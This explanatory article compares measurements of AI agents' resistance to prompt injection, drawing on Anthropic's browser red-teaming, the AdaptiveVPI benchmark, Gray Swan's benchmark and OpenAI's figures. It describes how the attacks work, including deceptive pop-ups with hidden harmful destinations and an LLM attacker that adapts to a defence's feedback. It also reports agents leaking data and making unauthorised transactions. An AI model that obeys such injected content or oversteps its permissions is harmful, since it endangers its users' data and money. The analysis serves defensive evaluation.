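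If the cleaner really has changed banks, her payment will be delayed until Ana phones her on a number Ana already has and updates the list herself.

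## How secure are current agents, and why do the measurements disagree?

Some current agents resist nearly all the planted instructions that professional testers write for them, while others follow the instructions in almost any plausible pop-up. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, with its strongest safeguards on, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In November, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues reported that attacks in their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, compromised defended agents in about 92% of runs.

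Both results can be right, because the tests used different models, defences and attacks. AdaptiveVPI includes no Claude, GPT or Gemini model, and Anthropic tested its safeguards only on its own models, so the two figures alone aren't enough to tell which of these differences matters most.

### What Anthropic tested

Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, wrote the injections for the browser test. Anthropic selected 129 scenarios in which the agent always saw the attack, either in a screenshot or in the text of a page, and kept them out of Claude's training. Each attack had ten attempts per scenario, and a program checked whether the injection had worked.

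Claude ran inside Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products, both without safeguards and in auto mode, which combines a detector with an action check. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attack attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, and 11 scenarios had at least one successful attack. In auto mode, no attacks succeeded. Neither figure applies to customers who use Cowork with auto mode off, because Cowork still runs the detector for them.

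Anthropic calls the test permissive towards the attacker, who could work on the scenarios directly and try many times. Real attackers rarely know how their target is set up, and repeated attempts may expose them. But Anthropic does not say in the card whether the red-teamers could revise their attacks after seeing auto mode block them. If they wrote the attacks against the model alone, the zero shows only that auto mode stops attacks not designed to get past it.

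### What AdaptiveVPI tested

AdaptiveVPI uses ten websites, including Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, with one ordinary task for each, such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television. A pop-up covers the page and asks the visitor to prove they are human, sign in or grant a permission. Each request has two wordings, which makes six pop-ups. The button leads to one of three harms: a file download, a sign-in form run by the attacker, or a page that asks for access. The combinations give 10 × 6 × 3 = 180 pages for each of the two types of agent, or 360 in total. The pop-up's text never mentions the harm, and the button's destination appears only in the page's code.

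The adaptive attacker is a language model. It starts with the user's task, the original pop-up and a plain description of how the defence works. It can rewrite the pop-up's title, message and button label within strict length limits, and choose between a few backgrounds. After each attempt, it receives the defence's output and writes another version. For SnapGuard, that output includes the measurements that triggered the alarm. The search ends when an attack succeeds or after ten attempts, counting the original pop-up. The researchers then test the chosen page in three new runs, so one lucky attempt does not count as a success.

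They count separately how often the agent reaches the attacker's page, interacts with it and is compromised. The agent counts as compromised if it requests the file, types anything into the sign-in form or grants access before any alarm.

Without a defence, the browser-use agent reached the attacker's page in every run that had one and interacted with it in 84.7% of those runs. The compromise rate was higher, at 89.3%, because it also includes downloads, which need only one click and no second page.

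All the agents in the main test ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The table compares the original pop-ups with the revised ones for four of the defences.

| Defence | Computer-use agent, original | Computer-use agent, revised | Browser-use agent, original | Browser-use agent, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | – | 89.3% | – |
| WARD, larger version | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
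| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| In-Context Defense | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Average of all defences tested | 78.2% | 91.9% | 81.4% | 92.0% |

Most of the defences barely reduced the success of even the original pop-ups, so the attacker had little to gain by adapting. Adapting mattered most against the few defences that had worked. SnapGuard had stopped many attacks because plain pages looked too smooth. The attacker was allowed to put a busy website screenshot behind the pop-up, which probably explains much of SnapGuard's sharp drop in effectiveness.

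Defences held up better against harms they were specifically designed to cover. In-Context Defense includes examples of refusing to enter a password, and kept compromise on the computer-use agent's sign-in pages to 46.7% even after revision. DeAction limited compromise to 43.3% on the browser-use agent's permission pages, because granting access is rarely part of a task such as finding a cheap television.

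The test may overstate how vulnerable the agents are in real use. The website behind each pop-up was only a picture, and the pop-up had a single button, so an agent trying to continue its task had little else to click. The test also counted an agent as compromised if it typed invented text into the sign-in form, even though that text would be useless to a thief.

### Why are the results so far apart?

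Most of the gap was present without any safeguards, when attacks succeeded in 3.70% of attempts on Opus 5 and about 90% of runs on Qwen. Auto mode can explain only the drop from 3.70% to zero, and adapting the attack can explain only the difference of 11 to 14 points between the original and revised pop-ups.

The remaining gap must come from the models, the attacks or the way each test counts success. Anthropic trains Claude to resist injections, which probably helps a lot. But AdaptiveVPI's pop-ups look like notices that legitimate websites routinely show, so a model that has learned to refuse injected instructions may still sign in when a shopping site seems to require it.

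| Difference | Anthropic's browser test | AdaptiveVPI | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | How Opus 5 responds to these pop-ups |
| Attack | Injections by professional red-teamers | Ordinary notices with a hidden destination | How often the red-teamers' attacks work on Qwen |
| Defence | Detector and action check together | One published defence at a time | Whether auto mode would stop these pop-ups |
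| Feedback to the attacker | The model's behaviour | The output of the defence, or of the agent if the defence is only a prompt | Whether red-teamers could beat auto mode after seeing its decisions |

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues partly tested whether the problem is specific to Qwen. They showed pages that had compromised Qwen in at least two of three runs, unchanged, to agents built on two other open models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. Average compromise rates were between 83.9% and 94.7%. These attacks therefore aren't specific to Qwen, but the larger of the two other models has only 30 billion parameters, and the test left out pages that Qwen resisted.

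Opus 5 would probably do much better than Qwen on these pages. It is harder to guess whether auto mode would bring Opus 5's rate close to zero. Auto mode's detector looks for content that resembles an injected instruction, and a sign-in notice might not resemble one. Auto mode's action check is more likely than the detector to catch the attack, provided it receives the address of the page where the agent is about to type.

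Earlier work on text attacks suggests that a defence may not hold once attackers study it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, many of which had looked strong against fixed attacks. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers, and got past all 12. Defenders usually have to publish or install a defence first, so attackers can then choose whichever method works against it. Anthropic cites this paper when it warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security.

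### Coding, computer use and browsing

Anthropic also tested its models on coding and on computer use through screenshots. Both tests used Shade, an automated attack tool made by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting.

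| Model | Coding, no safeguards | Coding, detector | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, detector | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 7.14% | 5.11% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 2.25% | 1.46% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.82% | 0.46% | 29.7% | 0% |

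The most surprising result is that, without safeguards, attacks hijacked Mythos 5 in 29.7% of browser attempts, about 32 times the rate for the smaller Sonnet 5. Yet Mythos 5 resisted attacks better than Sonnet 5 in computer use and only slightly worse in coding. A good score in one setting is therefore weak evidence of security in another. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The red-teamers may have found a style of attack that works especially well on Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, but the card doesn't include which models they practised on.

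Browsing looks riskier than the other settings for three of the four models, but professional red-teamers wrote the browser attacks and an automated tool wrote the rest. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the browser rather than the attackers' skill.

Reasoning before acting had no consistent effect either. Without it, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 rose from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but fell from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser.

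The coding test may also make the newest models look more secure than they are, because Shade was trained against an earlier set of models and then used to attack the latest ones. If that earlier set included Opus 4.8, Shade had been trained to exploit the weaknesses of Opus 4.8 but not those of Opus 5.

Even so, the improvement in computer use since early 2026 looks too large for that to explain fully. In Anthropic's February tests on a graphical interface, 200 attempts were enough to break Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases, which would match 11 of 14 scenarios. In July, 200 attempts were enough to break Opus 5 in only one of 14 scenarios.

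### Ten attempts are not ten independent chances

The browser results show whether repeated attempts succeed or fail independently of each other. Opus 4.8 gave way in 31.5% of attempts. If every attempt had that chance, whatever the scenario, then the share of scenarios broken within ten attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.315)¹⁰ ≈ 98%

That is 126 of the 129 scenarios, but the attacks broke only 81. The third column below shows the result of the same calculation for the other models.

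| Model, without safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken if attempts were independent | Scenarios actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 126 | 81 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 125 | 71 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | about 40 | 11 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | about 12 | 9 |

Successful attacks on Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cluster in certain scenarios. About 406 of 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, or about five out of ten per scenario where any succeeded and none in the other 48. About 48 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or more than four out of ten per scenario in the 11 where any did. About 12 attempts against Sonnet 5 succeeded, spread over nine scenarios, which is close to what independent chances would produce.

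The average success rate, 3.70% for Opus 5, is a fair guide to the risk from an attacker who gets one try at a random user. But many attackers can buy access to the same agent and test attacks on it first. An attacker who finds one of the 11 scenarios where Opus 5 is weak has an attack that works almost half the time. Attackers would probably gain little by repeating an attack in one of the other 118 scenarios.

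Clustering also makes a result of zero less reassuring. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, zero successes would make a true success rate above about 0.2% per attempt unlikely. But attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so the effective sample size is closer to 129, the number of scenarios, and the earlier limit of about 2% of scenarios is safer to use.

### Gray Swan's competition and benchmark

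Shared tests make it easier to compare different companies' models. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition, run by Gray Swan, in which people tried to hijack agents by planting instructions in the material the agents read. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI testing institutes helped write the paper.

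Gray Swan and its partners then built a benchmark from 28 new scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. Competitors looked for attacks that would make an agent leak private data, delete files, compromise a system or send money. The organisers removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that worked across several models. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

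| Model | Within one attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% |

The models rank differently here than in the browser test. Mythos 5 does better than Sonnet 5 against Gray Swan's attacks, and when Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it announced that the model had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Someone who chose a model for a browser agent from that result alone would have picked one against which 29.7% of attack attempts succeeded in the later browser test without safeguards.

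Small differences in the table probably mean little. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.6% for Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse, and the benchmark tested Claude models without extra safeguards.

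The benchmark replays a fixed collection of attacks, so it measures resistance to those that people had already found on other models. An attacker who could study Opus 5 and revise the attacks might do better. The collection can also penalise models that took part in the original contest, so Anthropic says its figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable with the others.

Versions 5.2 of Fable and Mythos came out on 9 November, so the July figures do not describe Anthropic's newest models.

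### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's measurements show a similar improvement and similar disagreement between tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's own tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find injections. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, and continued the approach with Astra. A good score against GPT-Red may therefore partly reflect training on attacks from the same model.

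Results for the three GPT-5.6 models suggest that this matters, because the models' ranking reverses between two sets of tests. In OpenAI's tests, Luna was the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 2.94%, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In Anthropic's results from the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol was the most resistant and Luna was the least resistant by a wide margin.

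On a larger Gray Swan collection of 1,810 attacks, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate was 20.0% on the collection that Anthropic used, so Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable. OpenAI also tested with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested with them off. Opus 5 is probably more resistant than Astra to this kind of attack, but only a test of both on the same collection could confirm it.

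Another test in the card shows that results can depend heavily on the setting. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task on a computer with no internet connection. The browser's local storage contained a message board with posts urging the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted 96.23% of ordinary indirect injections, followed the board's instructions 52% of the time. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed its instructions.

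An agent can also cause harm with no attacker present. OpenAI gave Astra workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files or accounts. Each task could be completed safely, but Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests. When its instructions specified which actions needed the user's approval, the rate was 4.3%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same instructions cut the rate from 38.0% to 7.4%.

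### Has anyone solved prompt injection in browsers?

The Decoder wrote in its headline that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection, but explained in the article that the zero result depends on auto mode.

Seven months before the card, OpenAI was more pessimistic about prompt injection. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses automated attackers to find and fix weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals exploit them. The post also compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI went on to say, as quoted by Gizmodo, that it expected a fast cycle of finding and fixing attacks to keep reducing the real-world risk.

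The two claims conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's result covers one product, one set of attacks and one month, while OpenAI's prediction covers every attack that someone might invent later. A perfect score in 129 scenarios therefore can't refute that prediction.

AdaptiveVPI gives some support to OpenAI's comparison with scams. Its pop-ups work by looking like something a reasonable visitor would accept, and people also fall for fake sign-in pages. A defence can block these pop-ups by flagging too readily, catching many legitimate ones as well, as the retrained WARD detector did. Anthropic's figure of zero would therefore be more convincing if it came with a false alarm rate.

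An imperfect defence can still change what attackers achieve. Without safeguards, the browser attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 81 of 129 scenarios, and auto mode reduced that to one. If results like this hold up against attackers who study auto mode, many criminals may decide it is easier to trick the user than the agent.

The current evidence therefore doesn't justify the word "solved". Anthropic's test shows that a frontier model with layered safeguards can withstand skilled attackers who have ten tries per scenario. The result doesn't extend to other companies' agents, to Claude with weaker safeguards, or to attackers who rehearse against auto mode itself. AdaptiveVPI suggests that anyone who can place a convincing pop-up on a page will usually succeed against small open models protected by the defences published so far.

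### Poisoned memory and long tasks

None of these figures measures an attack that enters an agent's memory in one session and takes effect in another. Neither Anthropic's injection tests for Opus 5 nor those OpenAI describes for Astra include one. OpenAI's message board test comes closest, because the hostile text was already on the computer when the task began, but the agent had not written that text and did not treat it as its own memory.

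A low injection rate may not hold for attacks through memory. Anthropic's detector inspects tool results. If an agent's software copies saved notes straight into the model's instructions, as OpenClaw does with some workspace files, a detector there might never examine them. The action check could still intervene, but buying ink from a shop listed in the user's saved preferences looks like a normal purchase.

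The tests also provide little evidence about tasks that last for hours. AdaptiveVPI stops its browser-use agent after eight steps and its computer-use agent after 12, and the pop-up is on the page from the start. Anthropic made sure its agents always encountered the attack, which is sensible for measuring resistance but doesn't show how often an agent would encounter one during a long task. In a working day of browsing, an agent could visit hundreds of pages written by strangers while its context fills up and its software replaces early instructions with summaries. The agent might resist an attack on each page considered separately and still lose track of a limit its user set that morning.
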